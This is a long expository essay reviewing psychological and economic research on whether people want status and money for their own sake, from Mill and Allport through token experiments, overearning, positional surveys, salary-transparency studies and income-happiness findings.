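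The online participants in the advice game were anonymous and could not build a reputation that would outlast it, so it is harder to argue that they expected some later benefit. Hertz and colleagues also cite experiments with a computer game in which two other players stop throwing the participant the ball. People felt worse when this happened, even if they knew the other players were programs designed to ignore them, and even if being ignored earned them money. The ball game tests the need for acceptance rather than the desire for status, but it shows that a social reaction can persist in someone who knows it serves no purpose.

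A habit should weaken when it is repeated without reward, and the advice game offers some evidence of this. According to the statistical models that Hertz and colleagues fitted, the odds of paying fell by roughly half over the 130 online rounds, and by somewhat less over the 190 rounds in the laboratory. Participants might have been learning that influence was worthless, or they might have become bored. A drive for influence would not have to fade this way, but boredom could reduce payments even if the drive persisted. An hour is also too short to show whether participants would eventually have stopped paying.

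Young children have had less time to form such habits. In *Anti-equality*, Sheskin, Bloom and Wynn (2014) let children aged 5 to 10 choose how to divide rewards between themselves and another child. Like children in earlier studies, they gave up rewards to avoid getting less than the other child. The 5- and 6-year-olds also accepted a smaller reward so that the other child would get less than they did. Sheskin and colleagues concluded that learning to be fair involves overcoming an early preference for being ahead.

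This is hard to explain as a habit that children gradually learn because being ahead brings benefits, since older children should then show it more strongly. But older children may have learned to hide it, and a 5-year-old with a sibling has already had years of practice at competing. The children were also comparing rewards, and nobody admired them for having more, so the experiment supports an early concern with having more than others much better than an early desire for status.

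Comparisons between cultures are of limited help. People in all five countries in the applause experiment were willing to pay for applause, but each explanation predicts this because respect is useful in all five. How much they would pay differed between countries, which is evidence against a drive that has the same strength everywhere and responds to the same signs of success. The Pennsylvania result is also evidence against such a drive, because the women there spent no more when applause was offered than when it wasn't. One of the four women who won the first stage said the congratulations embarrassed her. Women may want respect as much as men do but have learned different ideas of what deserves admiration, and so not value applause for winning a card game.

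## How money comes to be wanted for itself

Money is too recent for people to have evolved a specific liking for it. Lea and Webley (2006) write in *Money as tool, money as drug* that money is about 3,000 years old, and that people who grow up without it learn to use it quickly when they move to a society that has it.

Rayo and Robson assumed that money is only a means. If some people want it for its own sake, either they learned to or it satisfies some older desire. Money is therefore a good case for testing whether experience alone can turn a means into an end.

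### Mill and Allport

The philosopher John Stuart Mill (1863), in *Utilitarianism*, held that happiness is the only thing people ultimately want, so he had to explain why some of them also seem to want money, fame or virtue for its own sake. He argued that people at first want money only for what it buys, since in itself it is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. But they come to associate it with so many satisfactions that having it begins to please them too. As evidence, he noted that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served are fading.

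Mill said that money had then become part of the person's happiness. A coin in a drawer can't literally be part of anyone's happiness, but knowing that it is there pleases the miser. The miser can still want the coin for itself. If this pleasure made the coin only a means, sweets would also be only a means to the pleasure of eating them, and nothing except pleasure could be a final goal. A more useful question is whether the miser's pleasure depends on expecting to spend the coin.

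Mill thought that power and fame, unlike money, each seem to bring some immediate pleasure of their own. But as with money, he thought most of their attraction came from association with the many other things they help people get. On his account, people may have a weak drive for power and fame, which experience can strengthen until it surpasses every other desire.

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, made a similar claim about adult motives in general, arguing against Freud and William McDougall, who traced all such motives to a few instincts. He called a motive functionally autonomous when it no longer depends on the motive it grew from, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living, became a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. Another is a workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when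 careful work loses him money. Allport also describes a businessman who has been secure for years but ruins his health, and sometimes his finances, to carry on with his plans, and a miser who learned thrift when he was poor and becomes more miserly after the need has gone.

These people may have found new reasons to replace the old ones. The banker might miss his youth, and the businessman might enjoy giving orders. Allport also cited experiments. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full. Other rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. Factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. In each case the behaviour outlasted its reward, but we can't tell from this whether the rats or the workers had come to want anything new.

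Allport named this phenomenon but only partly explained it. Saying that the miser's thrift has become autonomous mostly repeats that he goes on saving. His partial explanation came in reply to McDougall, who had asked why people don't develop a growing urge to walk or get dressed, since they practise both every day. Allport answered that only unfinished activities motivate people. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but an adult who has mastered walking does it to get somewhere. Interests last when nobody can complete them, as with art or science.

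Making money fits this description well, because a person can always make more. But that is true of everyone who earns a wage, and few of them become misers. Allport's answer also leaves out how learning could change what a person finds rewarding.

### Learning to work for tokens

Psychologists who studied animal learning proposed that money comes to be wanted for itself through conditioned reinforcement. A reinforcer is anything that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Food is a reinforcer without training, and a neutral object can become a conditioned reinforcer if food regularly follows it.

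In the 1930s, John Wolfe and John Cowles tested whether chimpanzees at Yale's primate laboratories would work for tokens. Wolfe taught the animals to put poker chips into a vending machine, which gave them a grape for each chip. They then lifted a weighted lever to earn more chips. They preferred chips that bought two grapes to chips that bought one, and they preferred both to brass chips that bought nothing. When one colour of chip bought food and another bought water, they tended to choose the food chips when hungry and the water chips when thirsty. Cowles found that chimpanzees would also learn new tasks for chips that they could exchange only later.

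Learning alone can therefore make an animal work for an object with no natural value. But Wolfe's chips could be exchanged for grapes throughout, and the animals' choices depended on what they could get for each chip and what they needed at the time. Animals that wanted the chips only for what they could get with them would have chosen the same way.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner applied the idea to money. He argued that if an object is paired with many different rewards, its effect no longer depends on whether the animal lacks any particular one. A chimpanzee that has eaten its fill may have little use for a food chip, but a person who has just had dinner still wants money. This explains why people nearly always want money, though they would also want it if they were simply thinking about all the things it can buy.

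As Singh and colleagues noted, learned rewards of this kind usually fade when the original reward stops coming. Kemp and Grace describe an exception in a commentary on Lea and Webley's article. Dogs that learned to jump over a hurdle to avoid an electric shock kept jumping long after the experimenters switched off the shocks, because a dog that always jumps in time never finds out that the shocks have stopped. Kemp and Grace suggest that some people who overwork are similar, because they fear a poverty they may never experience.

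That could explain Allport's miser, who was once poor. But it would mean that his saving had never become autonomous. He would still be saving because he feared poverty, even though he was no longer at risk of it.

### Values that outlast their source

Reinforcement learning theory describes more exactly how a learned value can persist. A learner can work out what a coin is worth by planning, using the fact that the coin buys a sweet and how much the learner values the sweet now. Or it can store one number for the coin, called a cached value, and adjust it after each experience. This saves effort because the learner doesn't have to think about what the coin leads to.

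A simple rule for adjusting the number is

new value = old value + *a* × (value of what followed − old value)

where *a*, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose that *a* is 0.1, a sweet is worth 1 to a child, and coins mean nothing to her at first. After she has bought 30 sweets, the cached value of a coin is 0.96. She then loses her taste for sweets. If she planned, and coins bought nothing else, she would stop wanting them immediately. If she relies on the cached value, a coin is still worth 0.96 to her. The value falls to 0.33 after ten disappointing purchases and to 0.04 after thirty.

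Experiments with rats have found a similar delay. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets, so that they no longer wanted the sugar. Rats made ill after earning 100 pellets pressed the lever less than rats that had not become ill, but those that had earned 500 pressed it about as much as before. This effect of extra training is harder to show in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training failed to make people less sensitive to a reward's loss of value.

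A person who relied on a cached value would want a coin without thinking about what it buys, which is one way to make sense of Mill's idea of association. But this doesn't make the coin a lasting final goal, because its cached value falls once coins stop leading to anything good. Under the simple rule above, a miser could prevent that fall by never spending, since he would never discover that there was nothing left he wanted to buy. In fuller versions of the theory, the value also falls while he holds the coin and nothing pleasant follows.

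If the desire for useless money rests on cached values, it should therefore persist for a while and then weaken. Mill and Allport both claimed that it grows, though neither measured anyone's desire for money over time. If they were right about even a few misers, learning must sometimes change what a person finds rewarding in itself, which the rule above does not do.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

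Lea and Webley grouped explanations of why people want money under two metaphors. According to Tool Theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. According to Drug Theory, money also affects people more directly, by imitating something they evolved to want. Lea and Webley use "drug" in an extended sense, for anything that motivates an animal without providing the benefit for which the motive evolved. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but provides no energy, and a male grayling butterfly will chase a cardboard disc as if it were a female.

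They accept that money is a tool but list many findings that they think Tool Theory can't explain:

- Children overestimate the size of coins, compared with similar objects.
- People judge pay and prices partly by the number of pounds or dollars, even when inflation has changed what these will buy.
- Young adults in Britain thought money an unsuitable present for their mothers, though people often find a book token of fixed value much more acceptable.
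- Some people hold on to a few old coins or notes that they can no longer use.

Most of these findings are weak evidence that people want money for its own sake. A woman who feels richer after a 3% raise, when prices have gone up by 5%, has misjudged what her money will buy, and she could make that mistake even if she wanted money only for what it buys. Money may be a poor present because it suggests that the giver made no effort. The old coins are more relevant, but Lea and Webley acknowledge that people generally lose interest very quickly in a currency that has lost its value. In countries with high inflation, people stop wanting the local currency and want dollars instead, as Tool Theory would predict.

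Lea and Webley tentatively suggest that money imitates the satisfactions of trading and of playing with small objects, both of which they think people evolved to enjoy. Several commentators found this unconvincing. Ainslie asked why an instinct for play or exchange should make coins look bigger. Belk argued that children are not naturally attracted to money and have to learn to want it. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors*, another of the commentaries, objected that the distinction between tools and drugs was too loose to be of much use in understanding money. Furnham doubted that money is even an especially strong motive, since research on work has often found that it motivates people less than most of them assume. In their reply, *Money: Motivation, metaphors, and mores*, Lea and Webley defended their view that money is an exceptionally strong motive and needs a biological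 explanation.

Drug Theory also includes two very different explanations. In one, money stimulates an inherited liking for trade, so the desire for money comes from a drive. In the other, money is an acquired end, wanted because of conditioning, as Skinner thought, or because an old motive has become autonomous. Lea and Webley count all of these as Drug Theory, so evidence against Tool Theory would not show which is right.

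Kemp and Grace predicted that if money works partly as a drug, people should overvalue frequent-flyer points, which resemble money but have far fewer uses. In one study, people in Britain would pay about £23 for 100 air miles that were worth between £7 and £12. In another, New Zealanders would pay a median of NZ$50 for 1,000 points, which were worth about NZ$12.50 judging by the price of cheap tickets. The results matched the prediction, but the people surveyed may not have known what the points were worth. It would be more informative to tell people the exact value first and see whether they still offered too much.

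### Earning more than one can use

In 2003 Christopher Hsee and three colleagues published experiments on what they called medium maximization. A medium is something like points or money, which people earn for their effort and then exchange for what they want. In one experiment, participants could do a six-minute task for vanilla ice cream or a seven-minute task for pistachio. Most chose the short task. For other participants, the short task earned 60 points, which bought vanilla, and the long task earned 100 points, which bought pistachio. Most of this group chose the long task, although most people who were asked preferred vanilla.

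The points didn't change what people could get, but they made the long task look more profitable. The same error could affect someone who takes a better-paid job without asking what the extra money is for. The participants probably used the number of points as a quick guide to which option was better, rather than valuing points in themselves. They had seen the points for only a few minutes and presumably wouldn't have wanted to take any home.

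Ten years later, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied why people earn more than they need in *Overearning*. Outside the laboratory, people may do so because they enjoy their work, want to leave money to heirs or fear bad luck, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The Retirement Game* points out. Hsee therefore designed an experiment that removed these reasons. According to Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*, he reasoned that if people still earned too much, the overearning would be real.

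Participants could listen to unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They knew from the start that they would then have five minutes to eat what they had earned and would have to give up any chocolates left over. According to *Mindless accumulation*, an online discussion of the experiment, participants who could earn chocolates quickly expected to eat 3.75 on average, earned 10.74, and ate fewer than half of those.

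This is a clear case of people working for something they couldn't use. Misjudged appetite cannot account for most of the excess, because they earned nearly three times what they had predicted they would eat. Hsee and colleagues attribute the result to "mindless accumulation", meaning that people worked until they were tired instead of stopping when they had enough. They do not conclude that people wanted chocolates for the sake of having them. A person can therefore accumulate far too much by not asking when to stop, without a drive for wealth or an acquired love of it.

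These participants kept earning chocolates after more were useless to them. People calculating how many they could use would have stopped, but the participants may not have been calculating at all. An experimenter could test this by interrupting them after each chocolate to ask whether they expected to eat another. If that ended the overearning, the cause was inattention. If they agreed that they could not eat any more but kept earning, that would be better evidence that they wanted the chocolates, or the earning, for its own sake.

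### Brain scans and reminders of money

In 2010, Guillaume Sescousse and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 heterosexual men as they played a game to win money or a look at an erotic picture. On each trial, the men saw which prize they could win and then had to press a button quickly. Both prizes increased activity in several of the same areas, including the ventral striatum, which responds to many kinds of reward. But in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, erotic pictures mainly activated the rear, while money mainly activated the front, which is thought to have evolved more recently.

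The shared activity could be taken to mean that the brain treats money as a reward in its own right. Lea and Webley drew a similar conclusion from an earlier study in which the prize was credit at an online bookshop. Brain areas associated with immediate reward responded when people won the credit, even though any books would take days to arrive. Lea and Webley thought this was the opposite of what Tool Theory predicts.

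But the brain also responds immediately to signs that a reward is coming. Kemp and Grace mention recordings of single dopamine cells, which are involved in learning from reward. The cells reacted to a signal that predicted a reward much as they did to the reward itself. A man who wanted money only for what it buys could therefore show the same brain activity as a miser. To tell them apart, researchers would have to scan people who knew the money they were winning could never buy anything.

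Other psychologists tried to study the effects of money by reminding people of it. In 2006, Kathleen Vohs and two colleagues reported nine experiments that used reminders such as unscrambling phrases about money or sitting near a picture of banknotes. People reminded of money worked longer before asking for help and were less helpful to others. In 2013, Vohs and another group reported that such reminders also made people more favourable to free markets and social inequality.

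Other researchers mostly failed to reproduce these effects. A project that repeated one of the 2013 experiments on more than 6,000 people at 36 sites found essentially no effect. Doug Rohrer and two colleagues also found none in four further attempts to reproduce the 2013 results. In 2019 Paul Lodder and colleagues combined the results of 246 experiments on money reminders. The average effect was moderate, but it was close to zero in experiments whose methods the researchers had registered in advance. This suggests that researchers published successes more often than failures. Even if the original results had held up, they would have revealed little about whether people want money as a means or as an end, since a reminder of money could make people think about independence in either case.

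### What money might still stand for

People who seem to want money for itself may want something it represents. Dewitte suggested that they want independence. A person with savings doesn't have to accept bad work or obey other people in hard times, so it makes sense to value money even in years when there is nothing to spend it on. Kniffin suggested that they want status. When a professional athlete who already earns millions demands more than a teammate gets, the salary is a public measure of who is better. Booth and Bouissac thought money satisfies an older instinct to hoard, which is found in many animals, including laboratory rats that will hoard even blocks of wood.

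The desire for independence or status can explain most of the cases described so far. Allport's businessman may be protecting his reputation, and his miser may be hoarding for security. The sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Lea and Webley quote on the miser, wrote that misers feel a specific sense of enjoyment and power. If they want that sense of power, money is still a means, even though they never spend it. If status is a drive, people could pursue money for status as persistently as if they wanted the money itself.

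On the hoarding account, people want to accumulate things whether or not the things are useful, so a miser should be nearly as happy collecting something other than money. If his desire were instead functionally autonomous, it should be specific to what he had learned to value, and a man who had spent forty years watching his bank balance grow would not be satisfied with a cellar full of grain.

In principle, we could test whether people still want money for security, independence or status by offering them these things without the money. Suppose a rich woman who lives simply could exchange most of her fortune for a guarantee that someone would pay for anything she ever needed, on her own terms, and that everyone would still think she was as rich as before. If she believed the guarantee and wanted her fortune only for security, independence and status, she should accept the exchange for a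 small additional payment. If she refused even a large one, and had no plans to give the money to heirs or charity, this would suggest that she wanted the money itself.

Her refusal would still not show that she had learned to want the money for itself, since an instinct for hoarding could also make her refuse. We would also need evidence that the desire depended on her experience, for example that people who grew up with coins became attached to coins, and people who grew up with bank cards to the numbers in their accounts. The desire would also have to last through years in which the money brought her nothing else, because a cached value could explain why it persisted for a shorter time.

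Nobody could offer a fully credible guarantee of this kind, but researchers could test a smaller version. They could let people earn credits over several months, then make the credits worthless and provide for free everything the credits used to buy. People who wanted the credits only as a means would stop earning them as soon as they understood the change, while people who relied on cached values would stop more gradually. If functional autonomy is right, at least some of them would carry on, even if the credits were secret and earning them was tedious.

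## Surveys and income records on relative rank and absolute wealth

If people want money partly for the rank it gives them, some of them should accept less of it to have more than others. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, tested this by asking people to choose between a world where they earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000, and one where they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so choosing the first world, which researchers call the positional choice, meant giving up half the purchasing power.

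Accounts differ on how many respondents made the positional choice, saying they would halve their income to be ahead of others. One account gives the lowest share, 33%, with 67% choosing the higher income. The same account reports that when every amount was multiplied by four, 48% made the positional choice and 51% did not. Other accounts say about half of the respondents made the positional choice.

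The answers also depend on the good. According to *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects such surveys, physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in a 1998 survey, and vacation time was the least. In another survey by Solnick and Hemenway, in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional. People made more positional choices about good things, such as restaurant meals, than about bad ones, such as potholes.

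Someone who wanted rank only because it is useful would answer similarly. Being more attractive than rivals helps a person win a partner, and being more intelligent than other applicants helps a person get chosen, but other people's longer holidays don't make one's own any shorter. But a drive for status would produce the same answers, because people admire beauty and intelligence more than long holidays.

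One survey found that women cared more than men about relative income and consumption, but Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey found no significant effect of gender, age or income. Students of economics, law and social sciences made more positional choices than students of technology and natural sciences. Their courses may have taught them to compare themselves with others, or people who already did so may have chosen those courses.

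People may also make a positional choice either because they want to be ahead or only because they mind being behind. To separate these motives, some researchers add a third world in which everyone has the same lower amount. A person who only minds being behind should like a world where everyone earns $50,000 as much as one where she earns $50,000 and others earn $25,000.

The larger problem is that the choices are hypothetical, so respondents lose nothing by giving a positional answer. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers structure the survey and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. Respondents may also not fully accept the condition about prices. Someone who earned half as much as everyone else could reasonably expect other people to get the best houses.

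*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) explains why actual choices are hard to interpret too. If people foresaw that they would dislike having richer neighbours, houses in rich areas would have to be relatively cheap to attract them. But buyers may not foresee it. A woman might buy a small house in a wealthy district because it impresses people in her old apartment building, and soon find herself comparing it with the larger houses around her. Her move doesn't show that relative position is unimportant to her. For this reason, much of the research compares people's incomes with how satisfied they say they are.

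### Easterlin's paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer people within a country tend to be happier than poorer ones, but that average happiness does not seem to rise as the country gets richer. He concluded that happiness depends on relative income, not absolute income. This would explain both findings, because if everyone's income doubled, half the population would still be below the median.

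Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this conclusion in 2008, finding that absolute income matters more than Easterlin thought. Many things people value, such as health, are better in richer countries, but Easterlin's view, taken literally, implies that a person in the middle of the income distribution would not care whether that middle was $50,000 or $5 million.

Money also seems to matter more where people have less of it. *Beggars do not Envy Millionaires* reports correlations between socioeconomic status and well-being of 0.10 to 0.36 in developing countries, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 in studies within richer ones. Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only 13% of the variation in well-being. We would expect this difference between countries if income mainly helps people meet basic needs, although it does not appear in every study.

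Even if average happiness has stayed flat, comparison with other people is only one possible reason. People may get used to their own higher incomes, as in Rayo and Becker's model. They may also change what they mean by "happy". Luttmer points out that if people call themselves happy when they are doing better than most, doubling everyone's income will not change the share who say so, even if everyone feels better. To test whether comparison matters, researchers have to look at people with similar incomes who live among richer or poorer neighbours.

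### Richer neighbours and higher ranks

Luttmer used an American survey of about 10,000 people, who were interviewed in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 7. He matched them to average earnings in their local areas, which had about 150,000 inhabitants each, and focused on people living with a spouse or partner at both interviews.

In his simplest model, happiness rises by 0.20 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of household income and falls by 0.20 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of average local income. Doubling a household's income is therefore associated with about 0.14 points more happiness, and doubling its neighbours' incomes with about 0.14 points less, so happiness would not change if both doubled.

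But people report their incomes inaccurately, which makes income look less important than it is. Luttmer therefore also predicted each couple's income from their industries and occupations. This made the estimated effect of their own income about three times as large as in his main model. It was also larger than the effect of their neighbours' earnings, though not by a statistically significant amount. According to these estimates, people whose incomes rise in step with their neighbours' do become somewhat happier.

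Richer areas might differ in other ways that make people unhappy. To reduce this problem, Luttmer estimated each area's earnings from its mix of jobs and what those jobs paid in other states, so that purely local events would have little effect on the measure. Unhappy people might also move to richer areas. When he compared the same people at the two interviews, the estimated effect of neighbours' earnings was about as large as before but significant only at the 10% level. Among people who had not moved, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful. His best evidence therefore comes from comparing different people.

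He also checked that people with richer neighbours were not just using the word "happy" differently. They worried more often about paying their bills and had more open disagreements with their partners about money, but not significantly more about sex or in-laws. Their scores on a depression scale were not significantly worse. The effect on happiness was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours, but no stronger among those who often saw relatives, colleagues or friends from elsewhere. This is good evidence that people compare themselves with their neighbours, since any rise in local prices caused by richer neighbours would affect sociable and unsociable people alike.

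Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, asked whether people care more about their income rank than about how their income compares with the local average. They used seven years of a British survey, with about 12,000 adults and 86,679 observations. They defined a person's rank as the share of the other people in the group who had lower incomes. Someone in a group of 11 who earns more than seven of the others has a rank of 0.7.

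They first ranked everyone in the sample together and used rank and the logarithm of household income to predict life satisfaction, in standard deviations.

| What the model includes | Effect of moving from lowest to highest rank | Effect of one unit of log income |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.288 | – |
| Income | – | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.302 | −0.006 |
| Both, comparing each person's answers in different years | 0.06 | 0.02 |

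When rank and income are both in the model, only rank has a statistically significant effect. But the model with rank explained 8.38% of the variation in life satisfaction, and the model with income explained 8.26%. Both figures include the contributions of age, employment and other characteristics. When everyone is ranked in one group, two people with the same income in the same year always have the same rank, so rank could predict satisfaction better just because satisfaction does not rise exactly in line with the logarithm of income.

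A better test is to rank people within smaller groups, because people with equal incomes can then have different ranks. Boyce and colleagues tried grouping people by region, by age, and by gender and education. In every case, rank predicted satisfaction better than either the person's own income or the group's average income.

The last row of the table compares each person with himself or herself in other years. The effect of rank is still significant, but only a fifth as large. Some of the original association probably came from lasting differences between people, such as cheerful people tending to earn more. Measurement error could also have reduced the estimate, because it matters more when researchers study changes.

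Boyce and colleagues also found that people above a person count for more than people below. Their best-fitting measure of rank was

number below / (number below + 1.75 × number above)

For the person with seven people below and three above, this gives 0.57 instead of 0.7. They add that income rank may be a proxy for social rank more generally, in which case people may care about respect rather than money itself.

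### What rank can buy

None of these correlations shows that people want rank for its own sake. Suppose two couples each earn $60,000. One lives in a town where most couples earn $50,000, and the other in a town where most earn $90,000. Each town has one good school, which takes only children who live nearby. The first couple can outbid most other couples in town for a house near the school, and the second couple can't. The first couple will probably be more satisfied, so rank would predict satisfaction in a survey even if neither couple cared about rank.

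Cole and colleagues modelled this kind of competition. Boyce and colleagues adjusted incomes for regional living costs, but that does not solve the problem, because the competition is over who can outbid whom for a particular house.

Luttmer tested some of these possibilities. If richer neighbours made people unhappy by raising house prices, renters should mind more than owners, whose homes gain value, but he found no difference. If the reason was schools, parents should mind more than people without children, but again he found no difference. He also tested whether high local earnings simply meant high local prices, by measuring people's own earning power from their age, education and the national pay for their kind of job, none of which depends on local prices. The effect of neighbours' earnings became smaller but was still significant.

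His results also give little support to the idea that people mind richer neighbours because they are competing for partners. If that were the reason, people who had never married should have minded most, but they showed little or no effect. He suggests that they are less settled and so compare themselves less with their neighbours. But the differences between married and unmarried people were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence.

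Rank may also bring better service, useful friends or more say in local affairs, and no survey can control for all such benefits. Researchers can instead change what people know about their rank without changing their incomes.

### Published salaries and tax records

In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, used the site to run an experiment at three University of California campuses. They e-mailed a random selection of employees to ask whether they knew about the site, and surveyed all employees there 3 to 10 days later. Just over 20% answered, and the main analysis covers 6,411 people.

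Almost half of the people who received the e-mail had used the site, compared with about 19% of those who did not receive it. At Los Angeles, 87% of the people who used the site because of the e-mail had looked up colleagues in their own department.

Card and colleagues compared employees with others in the same department, keeping faculty and staff separate. Among those earning less than the median, the e-mail reduced satisfaction with pay and work by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised by 4.3 percentage points, or about 20%, the share who said they were very likely to look for another job. These effects were concentrated among the lowest-paid quarter. Employees above the median became no more satisfied.

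These averages include many people who ignored the e-mail. It led only about 28% of recipients to use the site, so the effect on that 28% could have been about 3.6 times the average effect. They may also have cared more than others about their relative pay, in which case the effect on a typical employee would be smaller.

The phrase "pay inequality" in the e-mail might by itself have annoyed low-paid employees. To check this, Card and colleagues sent some people at Los Angeles an e-mail with similar wording about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. This second e-mail had no significant effect on low-paid employees' satisfaction or plans. Between two and three years after the experiment, the lowest-paid quarter of those who had received the original e-mail were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

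The experiment avoids most of the problems with the surveys. Nobody's salary, house or school changed in the few days between the e-mail and the survey, and their coworkers' opinions of them probably didn't change much either. Card and colleagues had varied how many people in each department received the e-mail, and found no sign that a person's response depended on whether coworkers had received it too.

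Norway provides a larger but less controlled case. In 2001 its tax records became easy to search online, so people could find out what almost anyone earned. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 to estimate that this change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

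The change did not affect what anyone's income could buy, so purchasing power can't explain the wider gap. But it did affect how people could treat one another. A man whose neighbours learn that he is rich may find it easier to attract a partner or find investors for a business. The Norwegian evidence therefore shows that visible rank matters to people, but shows less clearly why it matters. In California, such advantages are a less likely explanation because the e-mail mainly changed what employees knew about their own position.

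### Rank as information

Knowing one's rank can be useful. Card and colleagues considered whether employees use colleagues' pay to predict their own. A junior lecturer who learns that her colleagues earn much more might expect a large raise later, and so be pleased. The low-paid employees became less satisfied, the opposite of what this theory predicts. But Card and colleagues do not think they can reject it completely, because someone could expect higher pay later and still report being less satisfied now.

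A less hopeful reading of the same information would fit the results better. The lecturer may conclude that her department doesn't value her, or that she could earn more elsewhere. Either conclusion would give her a reason to look for another job, even if she cared only about her own pay. A colleague paid above the median would learn nothing that called for action, which could explain why only the low-paid responded. Resentment at unfair treatment, which people can feel without wanting to be ahead of anyone, may also have played a part, because the satisfaction measure included a question about whether the department set pay fairly.

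Employees' responses were more closely related to their pay rank than to the gap between their pay and the median. When Card and colleagues included both measures, only rank had a significant effect. This counts against the idea that employees cared only about what they could earn. If they did, they should have responded more to a larger gap, since a gap of $20,000 suggests a bigger opportunity than a gap of $2,000.

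Lotteries help separate comparison from information, because a neighbour's win doesn't show what anyone else could earn. In a study of a Dutch lottery that Card and colleagues cite, Peter Kuhn and three colleagues found that people did not become less happy when their neighbours won. If people simply wanted to be richer than their neighbours, those wins should have bothered them. Luttmer's respondents may therefore have minded something that usually goes with higher earnings, such as greater respect or evidence of greater ability. But a single prize changes a family's way of life less than a permanently higher salary does, so neighbours may have less to compare themselves with.

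A laboratory experiment suggests otherwise. Researchers varied how many points participants and another person received, and whether the points were worth money, then measured how participants felt about the result. Participants liked points more when they could exchange them for money, but they disliked having fewer than the other person just as much when the points were worthless. Worthless points can't buy a house or predict a salary, so these participants seem to have minded being behind for its own sake, or out of a habit formed outside the experiment.

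They did not seem to enjoy having more points than the other person, and the University of California employees above the median were no happier for learning where they stood. Both results suggest that people want to avoid being behind more than they want to be ahead. That motive alone would not explain why someone who is already the richest person he knows keeps trying to get richer.

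## Whether the desire for wealth runs out

The richest person in a social circle may keep earning because more money still makes him happier, because he wrongly expects it to, or because he doesn't think about whether to stop, like the participants in Hsee and colleagues' experiment who earned more chocolates than they could eat. Researchers have therefore measured how happy people are at different levels of income and wealth, asked them how much they want, and checked whether the rich stop accumulating. These results need not agree, because someone could stop gaining well-being from more money without ever ceasing to seek it, and "satiation" can refer to either stopping point.

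### Income and everyday happiness

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses from US residents to a daily Gallup survey. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They also answered yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment, worry or sadness.

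Ladder scores rose with income, even among the highest earners. People with household incomes above $120,000 scored 0.23 points higher than those between $90,000 and $120,000, who scored 0.23 points higher than the group below them. But the top two groups reported almost the same emotions. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that day-to-day feelings stop improving at about $75,000, the middle of the third group from the top.

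If so, someone who wants money only to make their days more pleasant should lose interest in earning more once they reach about that income. The ladder scores may keep rising because people judge their lives partly by how much they earn. In that case, extra money would mainly serve as a measure of how well they are doing.

In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) found no plateau in happiness as income rose. He used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was nearly the same above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109).

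A logarithmic relation means that happiness rises by the same amount with every doubling of income. In Killingsworth's data, median happiness was about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. The higher income is about four doublings above the lower, so each doubling goes with a rise of about 1.2 points. Doubling an income of $1 million takes 20 times as many dollars as doubling one of $50,000. If the relation holds at all incomes, more money always helps, but an extra dollar helps a millionaire very little.

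The two researchers then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they looked separately at the happier and less happy people within each income group. Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose quickly with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all (the slope fell from 1.90 to 0.34). At the 30th percentile, the slope changed little, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, it became steeper above $100,000. They suggest that money relieves some kinds of misery up to a point, but that a higher income does not relieve what remains, such as bereavement or depression.

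They also explained why the Gallup data had seemed to show a plateau for everyone. Most people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers to the yes-or-no questions, so the survey could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Similarly, a test that healthy old people pass easily can detect dementia but can't rank healthy people by cognitive ability.

These analyses had all fixed the possible turning point in advance. Bennedsen (2024), in a paper also called *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated it from the same data and found that happiness was flat above about $200,000, even among the happiest people. But the app recorded income in bands, and only three of them, with slightly more than 9% of the sample, lie above that point. There is therefore much less evidence for the flat stretch than for the rise before it, and Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing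 definite conclusions. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites work that found no relation at all between income and daily happiness in another dataset, the American Time Use Survey.

Income is only weakly related to happiness, regardless of where the curve flattens. The correlation between happiness and log income in Killingsworth's data is 0.09. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. Both results also compare different people, and being happier may lead people to earn more.

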